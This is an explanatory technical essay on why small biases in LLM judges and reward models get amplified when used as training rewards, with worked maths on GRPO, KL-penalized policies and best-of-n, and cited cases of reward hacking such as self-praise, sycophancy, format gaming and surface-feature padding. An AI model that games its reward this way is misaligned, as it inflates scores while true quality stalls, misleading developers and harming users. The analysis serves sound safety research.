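# Why judge biases tolerable in evaluation become exploitable under optimization

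## What a judge does in evaluation and in training

A judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of language models. Developers use judges because much of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. A simple program can check a sum, but not whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and kind. Human graders can check this, but it takes time and money. A second language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own.

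In evaluation, a judge marks finished outputs, and developers use the marks to decide which of two models is better or whether a new version has improved. In training, the marks serve as a reward, and the training procedure changes the model so that its outputs earn higher marks. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, call the language-model judge the dominant way of evaluating models and describe a growing use of judges as the source of reward on tasks that no program can check. In their own set-up, one judge scores a model's medical answers while the model trains, and another grades the trained model on a medical benchmark.

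A judge with small, known faults can work well in evaluation but badly in training, because the two use its score differently.

### Kinds of judge

The oldest kind in common use is the reward model, a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the usual recipe follows the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

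P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a reward model gives responses A and B the same score, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 50 percent, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73 percent. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a single score means little by itself.

A language model can be prompted to act as a judge without special training. The developer writes instructions, adds the user's question and one or more responses, and asks for a verdict. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, which tells the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard the length and order of the responses. Only measurement can show whether the judge does disregard them.

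A rubric verifier checks a response against a list of criteria, often written for that one prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model returns true or false for each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total of all the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for plain wording. A response that meets the first and last criteria scores 7/10. The language model in a rubric verifier is usually a prompted one, so rubric verifiers overlap with prompted judges. Where an answer key or a set of software tests exists, an ordinary program can replace the language model.

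Judges also differ in how many responses they read at once. A pointwise judge reads one response and returns a score. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that this score cannot depend on the other candidates or their order. A pairwise judge reads two responses and picks a winner without scoring either one, and swapping their order can change the verdict. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preference data, and pointwise scoring with work that needs an absolute mark, such as rubric grading. Developers use both approaches with reward models, fitting them to pairs and then using them to score single responses.

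### How researchers measure a judge's accuracy

Researchers evaluate a judge by assembling a fixed set of responses, obtaining labels they treat as correct, and counting how often the judge agrees with those labels. For a pairwise judge, the result is the share of pairs in which it picks the labelled winner. For a rubric verifier, it is the share of true-or-false verdicts that match the labels. Zhang and colleagues took their labels from a majority vote of three stronger models. Besides the judge's overall accuracy, they reported the share of met criteria that it marked as met and the share of missed criteria that it marked as missed.

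A reference judge is a stronger judge or panel used only to measure the result. It stands in for true quality, which is whatever the judge is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe true quality directly on open-ended tasks, so agreement with a reference judge is the best available approximation, although the reference judge is also imperfect. In a static audit, a developer measures a judge's errors on fixed outputs before training any model against it.

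Accuracy measures how often a judge errs, but not what its errors have in common. Suppose a judge picks the wrong response in 100 of 1,000 pairs. It is 90 percent accurate whether those 100 pairs are unrelated or are all pairs in which the worse response was more boastful. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between judgment error and judgment bias. A judge makes a judgment error when it misestimates quality because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to do better. It shows judgment bias when its verdict shifts with a feature unrelated to the task while quality stays the same. The bias feature is the property of a response that earns the undeserved points, which is boastfulness in this example.

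### From a score to a training signal

The model under training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It helps to think of a policy as a probability distribution: for each prompt, it gives every possible response some probability, mostly tiny. Training shifts probability from some responses to others. With a judge as the source of reward, the procedure is a loop:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample responses to them from the current policy.
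2. Run the training judge on every response to get a score.
3. Adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.
4. Go back to the first step, with fresh responses from the adjusted policy.

Lambert notes that such runs often last for thousands of batches or more. The third step uses a policy gradient. For each response, the algorithm computes the change in the weights that would make that response more probable, then multiplies it by the judge's rating of how good the response was. A negative rating makes the response less probable. No step in the loop measures true quality, so the algorithm treats two responses with the same score as equally good, even if a careful reader would prefer one.

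Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, computes that number by comparing responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so four responses with scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6 receive roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. A judge that scores every response two points too high does no harm under this rule, because subtracting the mean cancels the excess, but an error that raises one response's score relative to the others affects the update.

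Most runs also include a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximizes the average score minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. Researchers also use the divergence as a gauge of optimization pressure, which is how strongly a procedure has moved outputs toward high scores.

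Best-of-n sampling applies optimization pressure without training. The developer samples n responses from an unchanged model, scores them with the judge and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n applies more pressure. Lambert points out that one can still measure the KL distance between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones, so best-of-n sampling can be compared with trained policies.

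In direct preference optimization (DPO), judging happens before training. The method, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on stored pairs of responses, each with a winner and a loser. It uses a simple loss to raise the winner's probability relative to the loser's, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The loss measures both probabilities against those of the starting model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison builds in the KL constraint.

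DPO in this form is offline because the responses exist before training begins. GRPO is online because each round draws new responses from the current policy. People can pick the winners for DPO, but according to Lambert, most of the popular datasets use a strong language model instead. In DPO, that judge's errors enter once, through the labels, and nothing scores what the policy writes later in the run.

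### Averaging over errors and searching for them

In evaluation, a model generates its answers independently of the judge, which then scores them. Some scores are too high (optimistic errors) and others too low (pessimistic errors), but the average score over a large set is off by only the average error. If the errors are rare, small, or affect the compared models about equally, the developer still reaches the right conclusion.

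Judge biases are tolerable in evaluation because the outputs don't depend on the judge. Under optimization they do, because each round produces more of whatever scored well in the round before. A high score can come from high quality or from an optimistic error, and the update reinforces both in the same way. Over many rounds, the outputs concentrate where quality and error combine to give the highest scores. Pessimistic errors also do damage, because good answers of a kind that the judge undervalues become rarer.

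Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, observe that almost all the error rates they collected were measured on fixed sets of outputs, whereas the outputs a verifier judges during training keep changing. They also distinguish errors that a policy can exploit from errors that it cannot. A random error depends on nothing in the response except whether it is correct, so training cannot reinforce a way of writing that makes the error more likely. A systematic error depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, which a policy can learn to produce.

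On this definition, a lack of skill can be as exploitable as a bias. A judge that cannot follow long proofs may pass a whole class of wrong ones, and a policy can learn to write them. An error matters for training when it recurs with something the policy controls.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the paper, a high score early in training usually goes with better work. Later, strong optimization carries the policy to kinds of output that were scarce in the judge's training data, where the score is a poor guide to quality. Past some point the score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, a stage known as overoptimization. That account fits many cases, but a policy can also raise its score by exploiting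 the judge's errors on quite ordinary sentences.

Self-praise is an everyday example. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as explicit self-commendation and lists it among the habits that developers have already met in real rubric-based training. Suppose a judge marks medical answers out of ten and gives half a point too much to any answer that closes with a line such as "This response is thorough and covers every part of your question." If an ordinary model writes such a line in 20 answers out of 1,000, the bias raises its average by a hundredth of a point. A rival model that does so equally often gets the same increase, and one that never does falls behind by a hundredth of a point. A developer who knew this could reasonably keep using the judge to compare models.

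Suppose the same judge now supplies the reward in training. Among several answers to one prompt, all of about equal medical merit, one happens to end with the self-praising line. The judge gives it the half point, so it scores higher than the others and the update makes it a little more probable. Similar endings on other prompts also become more probable, because the update changes weights that every prompt shares. The next batch contains more of these endings, and the judge gives each one the half point again. A better diagnosis would also raise the score, but it is harder to produce than a line of a dozen words.

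If training continues this way until all 1,000 answers end with the self-praising line, the bias inflates the average score by half a point, fifty times as much as before, even though the judge still adds the same half point to each such answer. If the policy had never written such a line during training, there would have been nothing to reinforce, and the bias would have gone unexploited. A static audit of the original 1,000 answers could have correctly measured both the half point and the 2 percent of answers with the line, but that percentage depended on the policy, which training would change.

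## How a small scoring bonus comes to decide which responses win

The half point for self-praise fits an additive model, in which the judge's score is the true quality of a response plus a bonus for some feature of it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward model's score in much the same way, into a part that tracks whether a response is acceptable and a "spurious" part that does not. The additive model is crude, since a real judge over-rewards many features at once, but it is enough to show how a small bonus behaves under optimization, and most of the calculations are simple.

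### A judge that picks the better response 91 percent of the time

Let q stand for whatever makes a response good, and z for the amount of the bias feature it contains. Across a model's ordinary responses, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are independent of each other. The feature does slight harm, and the judge overpays it:

true quality = q − 0.05z

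score = true quality + 0.3z = q + 0.25z

Two responses drawn at random differ by Δq in q and Δz in z. Their true quality differs by Δq − 0.05Δz and their score by Δq + 0.25Δz, so the judge picks the worse response when these two differences have opposite signs. On a plane with Δz on the horizontal axis and Δq on the vertical, the pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the share of directions in which the signs differ. True quality is tied along a line of slope 0.05, and the score is tied along a line of slope −0.25. The angle between these lines is 2.9 + 14.0 = 16.9 degrees, so the judge is wrong on 16.9/180, or 9.4 percent, of pairs and right on about 91 percent.

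The judge's mistakes also do little harm, because they occur on pairs with nearly equal q. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring of two random responses gets about 96 percent of the improvement a perfect judge would give.

Suppose training raises z by 20 standard deviations and leaves q unchanged. The score rises by 0.25 × 20 = 5 and true quality falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1, which makes the average response worse than about 84 percent of the original ones. No static audit would have contained such a response, because a normal variable essentially never falls 20 standard deviations from its mean. But a policy can easily produce one. If ordinary answers contain one exclamation mark on average, with a standard deviation of one, the policy only has to write an answer with 21 of them.

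The model may be unable to raise q by even two or three standard deviations, because it would have to solve problems it can't yet solve, and a fully correct answer leaves nothing further to gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, reports that when a reward covers both correctness and format and the problems are too hard, the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The model can put a number in a box without solving the problem. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features increased them until its answers hit the token limit. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. This is an extreme case because the proxy rewarded surface features by design, but it shows how far a policy will push a feature it can vary freely.

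### The best policy under a KL penalty

How far optimization moves q and z depends on its strength. From here on, β stands for that strength, and the weight on the KL penalty, which was β in the previous section, becomes 1/β. (The literature uses the letter both ways.) Write π₀ for the starting policy, π for a candidate policy and r(y) for the judge's score of response y to some fixed prompt. The penalized objective is then

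J(π) = average of r under π − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀).

The solution has a closed form. Define a new distribution by multiplying each response's starting probability by the exponential of β times its score, then dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β) × [ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + ln Z]. Put this into J and the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

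J(π) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second term is smallest only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for a finite set of responses.

Z cancels from the ratio of any two responses, so what matters is the gap in their scores. If A scores d points more than B, optimization multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(βd). For a yes/no feature that is independent of quality, the responses with the feature and those without it have the same spread of quality, and the quality terms cancel as well. What remains is

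new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(β × bonus).

With a bonus of 0.5, the prevalence of the feature changes as follows.

| β | Odds multiplied by | From 5 percent | From 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 148 | 89% | 13% |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a half-point bonus means that a response with the feature beats an equally good one without it only 62 percent of the time. Rarity gives limited protection against optimization pressure β, because the starting odds enter through a logarithm. A feature that starts in 5 percent of responses reaches half of them at β = 5.9. A feature that starts in one response out of a million is 50,000 times rarer, but by the formula it reaches half at β = 28, less than five times the pressure.

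The size of the scores matters here, and not only their order. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it. A judge that doubles all its scores ranks every pair exactly as before, but at β = 4 it takes the feature from 5 percent to 74 percent instead of 28. (GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes this sum.)

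OpenAI ran into a bonus of this kind in 2025 and 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. The personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. In the odds formula, a factor of 80 corresponds to a β × bonus of about 4.4, although the personality's own instructions may account for some of that factor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data, but that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

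These calculations all treat π\* as an ideal policy, assuming that training can set the probability of every response separately. A real policy has shared weights and learns from the responses it happens to sample. In the ideal case, the bonus doesn't displace quality. At β = 10, a one-point advantage in quality multiplies a response's relative probability by 22,000, while the feature multiplies it by 148, so the most likely responses have both. In a real training run, the policy often learns the feature before it learns to improve quality.

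### Which features grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case, in which a feature may be related to quality and the judge's bonus for it may vary. Sycophancy is the habit of endorsing a user's beliefs even when they are false, and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The theorems also hold for any other property g of a response, and the proofs rely only on the formula for π\*.

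The average of g under π\* is the average of g × exp(βr) under the starting policy, divided by Z, and Z is itself the average of exp(βr). Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting policy's responses. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A property therefore grows exactly when the responses that have more of it tend to carry more exponential weight. It makes no difference whether the judge pays for the property itself or for something that travels with it.

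For a yes/no property with starting prevalence p, the identity becomes

change in prevalence = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among responses with the property and m₀ the average among those without. In the earlier example at β = 4, holding quality equal, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.32. The formula gives 0.0475 × 6.39 / 1.32 = 0.23, which takes 5 percent to 28.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1. If no response has the feature, there is nothing to reweight, and if every response has it, the judge gives them all the bonus and none gains an advantage. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. If a model has high confidence in a fact and states it whatever the user believes, p is near zero and optimization has almost nothing to amplify. In practice, a feature can also be too rare to appear in the samples of a finite run, so the one-in-a-million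 feature is less likely to be amplified than the odds formula suggests. Some experimental evidence supports this. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy too weak to produce the trigger for a verifier's error can't exploit it, and that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

When optimization pressure is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and average g changes by roughly β × Cov(g, r). For a yes/no feature, this is β × p(1 − p) × the gap between the average scores with and without the feature. In the example, the approximation gives 7.4 percent at β = 1, where the true figure is 8.0 percent, but 14.5 percent at β = 4, where the true figure is 28 percent, so it is useful only for small β.

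The proof uses a lemma that, at any strength β, the average of g grows with β at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the policy at that β. An audit of the starting policy measures this covariance only at β = 0, but the covariance changes as the policy changes. In the example, it is 0.024 at the start and 0.125 when half the responses have the feature, so the average grows about five times as fast then as at the start.

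Increasing β can also reverse the direction of the effect. As β rises, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few extreme responses can outweigh a difference in averages. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every response with the feature scores 1, while responses without it mostly score 0 but occasionally score much higher. For example, if 1 percent of the responses without the feature score 3 and the rest score 0, the average score is 1 with the feature and 0.03 without it. If 30 percent of responses have the feature at the start, about half have it at β = 1. Past β = 2.25 the share is below 30 percent, and by β = 5 it is 0.2 percent, because the rare responses that score 3 now carry most of the weight. The reverse case is more worrying. A judge could score a bad habit lower on average and pass an audit of average scores, yet suppress the habit in a short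 run and amplify it in a longer one, because a few responses with the habit score very highly.

For best-of-n sampling the corresponding result is

change in g = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Barring ties, this describes the procedure exactly, with no idealized training in between. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them has no effect. What counts is the size of the bonus relative to the spread of quality among the candidates. With quality spread over a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.5 and a starting prevalence of 5 percent, best-of-16 raises the feature to only about 10 percent, and even n = 1,000 leaves it just under 20. If all the candidates are equally good, a response with the feature wins whenever one of the sixteen has it, and that happens 56 percent of the time.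 A small bonus decides the winner mainly where there is little else to decide it.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The covariance identity implies that random rewards should change nothing on average, because they have no covariance with anything. Possible explanations for the Qwen result are that a clipping step in the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has, or that the model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Either way, a training algorithm can change a policy in ways that the score did not favor.

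### Sycophancy in open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions to which earlier researchers had added a user's mistaken view. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is..."). In another, the user challenges the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they sampled 128 responses from the same model, 64 under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored all the responses.

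On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the correcting ones. The share was similar across question sets and the three reward models, and slightly larger with the "are you sure" challenge. These judges would therefore look acceptable on average, since they scored the correction higher on most prompts, even though they scored the false answer higher on a large minority.

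The team split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n to a separate model, with the same reward model choosing the winner. As n increased, the share of sycophantic winners rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is a fair test of the theory because the gap was measured on one set of responses and used to predict results on another. The prediction could also have failed, since the mean gap guarantees the direction only under weak optimization pressure. A publicly available checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, which is consistent with the mechanism, but a single checkpoint can't isolate it.

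The measured gap may not reflect a preference for agreement alone. The two instructions also change the tone of the responses, and a reward model that favors an encouraging or confident style would also show a gap. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. A policy rewarded for an encouraging tone that comes with agreement will still end up agreeing more, but the distinction matters a great deal to anyone trying to remove the bias.

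With human preference data, the gap comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that when a Bradley–Terry model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the average gap is positive if and only if the log-odds of preferring agreement, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, are positive. The agreeing response can win most pairs and the average gap can still be negative, because a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters working under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case checking whether they agree with each other won't remove it.

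The same paper on sycophancy derives the smallest correction that would stop the growth, which is to subtract (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing response whenever that quantity is positive. For a feature independent of quality, the correction equals the bonus. It is hard to know which responses to penalize, because a detector of agreement also makes mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that an audit can give the same result whether a fix has removed a bias, overcorrected it or moved it onto a correlated feature.

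### When true quality falls

None of this yet implies that training makes responses worse. In the example with normal q and z, reweighting by exp(β × score) raises the average of q by β and the average of z by 0.25β. True quality rises by 0.9875β and the score by 1.0625β, so quality rises by about 0.93 points for each extra point of score, however hard one optimizes. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a similar result for normally distributed quality and error, using a threshold on the score instead of a KL penalty. They call this case benign because quality keeps rising, even though the correlation between score and quality among responses above the threshold shrinks toward zero.

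The one-point fall in the worked example requires z to move without q, and normal distributions alone don't produce that. Under the formula, raising z by 20 also raises q by 80, and no answer is 80 standard deviations better than average.

A ceiling on quality changes the outcome. If q is instead uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, with the same mean and standard deviation as before, the judge still picks the better of two random responses about 91 percent of the time. The averages under π\* are now as follows, with KL divergence in nats (natural-log units).

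| β | KL | z | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.51 |
| 40 | 54 | 10 | 4.21 | 1.21 |
| 80 | 205 | 20 | 6.72 | 0.72 |

True quality peaks near β = 9. Beyond that, q can barely increase, but z keeps rising, and each unit of z lowers true quality by 0.05. Near β = 140, the policy is no better than the one it started from, even though its score is above 10. The decline in true quality is not visible in the score curve.

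If the feature had been harmless, true quality would have levelled off near 1.73. Quality declines only if the feature does some harm, which can be indirect. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system that divides limited resources among several things people care about, guided by a measure that omits some of them. They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Similarly, self-praise in a medical answer does no direct medical harm, but once the answer reaches its word limit, each sentence of self-praise replaces one about the patient.

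Quality can also fail to rise because the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study optimization with a KL penalty and prove that, when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high scores with almost no divergence from the original model and no gain in quality.

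Suppose the judge's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. An error over 1,000 then occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such a response once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1.5 at a divergence of 0.013 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1.1 nats. True quality barely changes, because 999 responses in a thousand are ordinary. With a threshold above 1,000, the same gain requires even less divergence. With tails like these, Z is infinite for every positive β, so the formula for π\* does not give a valid policy.

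These policies exist, but the theorem doesn't show that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both score and divergence would grow large. They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound.

Their measurements suggest that the open reward models of the time were in the light-tailed case. The measurements covered the scores two of these models gave to 30,000 random token sequences, and the scores one of them gave to 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though one was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense didn't find an efficient exploit either. Producing its best find 1 percent of the time would have required over 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02 points. The search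 covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare, enormous errors.

If tails are light, something else must explain why true quality declined in earlier experiments with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors aren't independent of quality, and that responses with large errors tend to be bad. The additive model partly supports this. In the calculation from *Optimal Use of Preferences*, a spurious feature that is independent of quality has no effect on how the quality of responses shifts, so the damage comes from how the feature varies with quality. In an extreme example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, low-quality responses have large, heavy-tailed errors, and optimization drives quality down to its minimum.

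Optimization can exploit a judge even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the judge makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2. Under strong selection, the top scores go almost entirely to middling responses that the judge overrated, because these are far more common than responses good enough to earn the same scores without error. Quality then stalls within one standard deviation of average, however high the scores go.

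## Why a correct ranking of models does not make a judge safe to train on

Developers often validate a judge by checking its model-level ranking, which orders models by their average scores. Training uses only the response-level ranking, which orders individual responses to the same prompt. A judge can make consistent mistakes in the response-level ranking and still get the order of the models exactly right.

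### How a shared bias cancels between models

Suppose three models have true mean quality of 5, 6 and 7, and the judge adds 0.5 to any response with a certain feature, such as a closing line of self-praise. If 20 percent of each model's responses have the feature, every average rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The judged means are 5.1, 6.1 and 7.1, so the order and the gaps are correct, and no check of the ranking could reveal the bias.

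The bias cancels because the three models show the feature equally often. A bias changes the gap between two models by the bonus times the difference in how often they show the feature. If the weakest model had the feature in 80 percent of its responses, its judged mean would be 5.4 and its gap to the middle model would shrink from 1 to 0.7. The order would stay the same even if one model always had the feature and the other never did, because the error can't exceed the bonus of 0.5. So small biases can change the ranking only of models that are close together. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives cases where a judge's uncorrected verdicts distort the order of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous responses.

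Two responses from the middle model to the same prompt both have a true quality of 6, but only one has the feature. The judge scores that one 6.5 and the other 6, and it makes the same mistake on every such pair from any of the three models. If training spreads the feature to all of the middle model's responses, the model's judged mean rises to 6.5 while its true quality stays at 6. The judge then ranks it above an untrained model with a true mean of 6.3 and a judged mean of 6.4. Training on the judge has removed the condition that made the judge's ranking correct.

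### What remains within one prompt

Training compares the policy's responses to the same prompt with each other, not with another model's responses. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves only the differences between those responses, and the best policy under a KL penalty also depends only on those differences. In the extreme case, a judge could recognize which model wrote a response and always return that model's true mean score. It would rank the models perfectly but give training no signal, because all of the policy's responses would get the same score.

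Responses from one policy to one prompt usually differ less in quality than responses from different models to different prompts, but the bonus stays the same size. Suppose quality is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 across a mixed pool of responses and 0.3 among one policy's responses to a single prompt. If the feature again appears in 20 percent of responses regardless of quality, the 0.5 bonus has these effects.

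| | Mixed pool | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to the bonus | 1% | 31% |
| How often a response with the feature outscores one without | 57% | 88% |
| Pairs that the judge orders correctly | 98% | 88% |

Without the bonus, both columns of the middle row would be 50 percent. A static audit on the mixed pool would measure the judge's accuracy at 98 percent, even though in training the feature determines the judge's choice in most comparisons where it appears on only one side.

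### GRPO divides out the size of the bonus

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is called the response's advantage. Take eight responses of equal quality, two of which have the feature, and call the bonus b:

mean of the group's scores above baseline = b/4

standard deviation = b × √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433b

advantage with the feature = 0.75b / 0.433b = +1.73

advantage without it = −0.25b / 0.433b = −0.58

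If the responses are otherwise equal, the size of the bonus cancels, so the advantages are the same whether it is 0.01, 0.5 or a million. Two correct answers scored 1 in a group with six wrong ones scored 0 would also get +1.73. (Some software computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If only one of the eight responses has the feature, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces each response with the feature more strongly when the feature is rarer. With the n − 1 version, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of K can exceed (K − 1)/√K, however large the reward.

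The division doesn't change the order of responses within a group because, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the advantage is a strictly increasing linear function of the score within that group. But it does change how much each prompt counts. Suppose that on one prompt four of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, and on another all eight are equally good but two get a bonus of 0.01. Without the division, the correct answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the two with the bonus get +0.0075, about a seventieth as much. With it, they get +1 and +1.73. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because with right-or-wrong rewards the extra weight goes to questions that are almost always or almost never solved.

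*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models for image generation often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, and that GRPO turns these negligible gaps into large advantages. With one reward model the images became oversaturated, and with another they grew unnaturally dark while the score kept rising. The paper instead scores each image by the share of pairwise comparisons it wins within its group. This should help when a pairwise judge has no consistent preference between near-equal images, because the wins are then spread across the group. But if the judge prefers the feature every time, the two responses that have it still get an advantage of +1.73, assuming comparisons between otherwise equal responses count as ties.

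Small gaps can also carry real information. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to score the responses of 18 models on the prompts of Alpaca Eval, a chat benchmark. Averaging the scores gave a rank correlation of 0.56 with Chatbot Arena. Converting the same scores into wins and losses on each prompt, which counts a small difference as much as a large one, raised it to 0.88. But with Mixtral-8x7B as the judge on another benchmark, Arena Hard, the conversion lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.27, so whether amplifying small gaps helps depends on what produced them.

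### Noise, rounding and other limits

The bonus size b cancels exactly only when the responses in a group differ in nothing except the feature. Real scores also vary with quality and with the judge's random error, which adds to the standard deviation. If this variation amounts to 0.2 points, a bonus of 0.01 gives an average advantage of only about 0.04, while a bonus of 0.5 still gives about 1.3. But the small bonus pushes consistently in one direction, while random error averages out. Over 10,000 groups, chance variation in the average advantage falls below 0.01, well under the 0.04 from the bonus. Long runs contain far more groups. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024 and eight responses per prompt, which makes at least 150,000 groups.

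Random error makes updates noisy, which slows learning or makes it erratic but doesn't favor a particular habit. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the division makes updates noisiest on prompts where rewards vary least.

Rounding can cancel the effect of a small bonus. If a judge gives whole-number scores and all eight responses receive a 7, every advantage is zero. But when quality lies just below a rounding boundary, a bonus of 0.01 raises the score by a whole point. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between two boundaries, this happens in about one in a hundred groups of equally good responses, and the responses with the feature then receive the full +1.73. With rounding, the size of the bonus therefore matters again, because it determines how often the bonus takes effect.

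Some developers undo the rounding to get a finer signal. Liu, Yu and colleagues had judges score from 0 to 9, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives 60 percent probability to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the result is 7.4. Moving one percentage point from the 7 to the 8 raises the result by 0.01, and GRPO can amplify even a difference that small.

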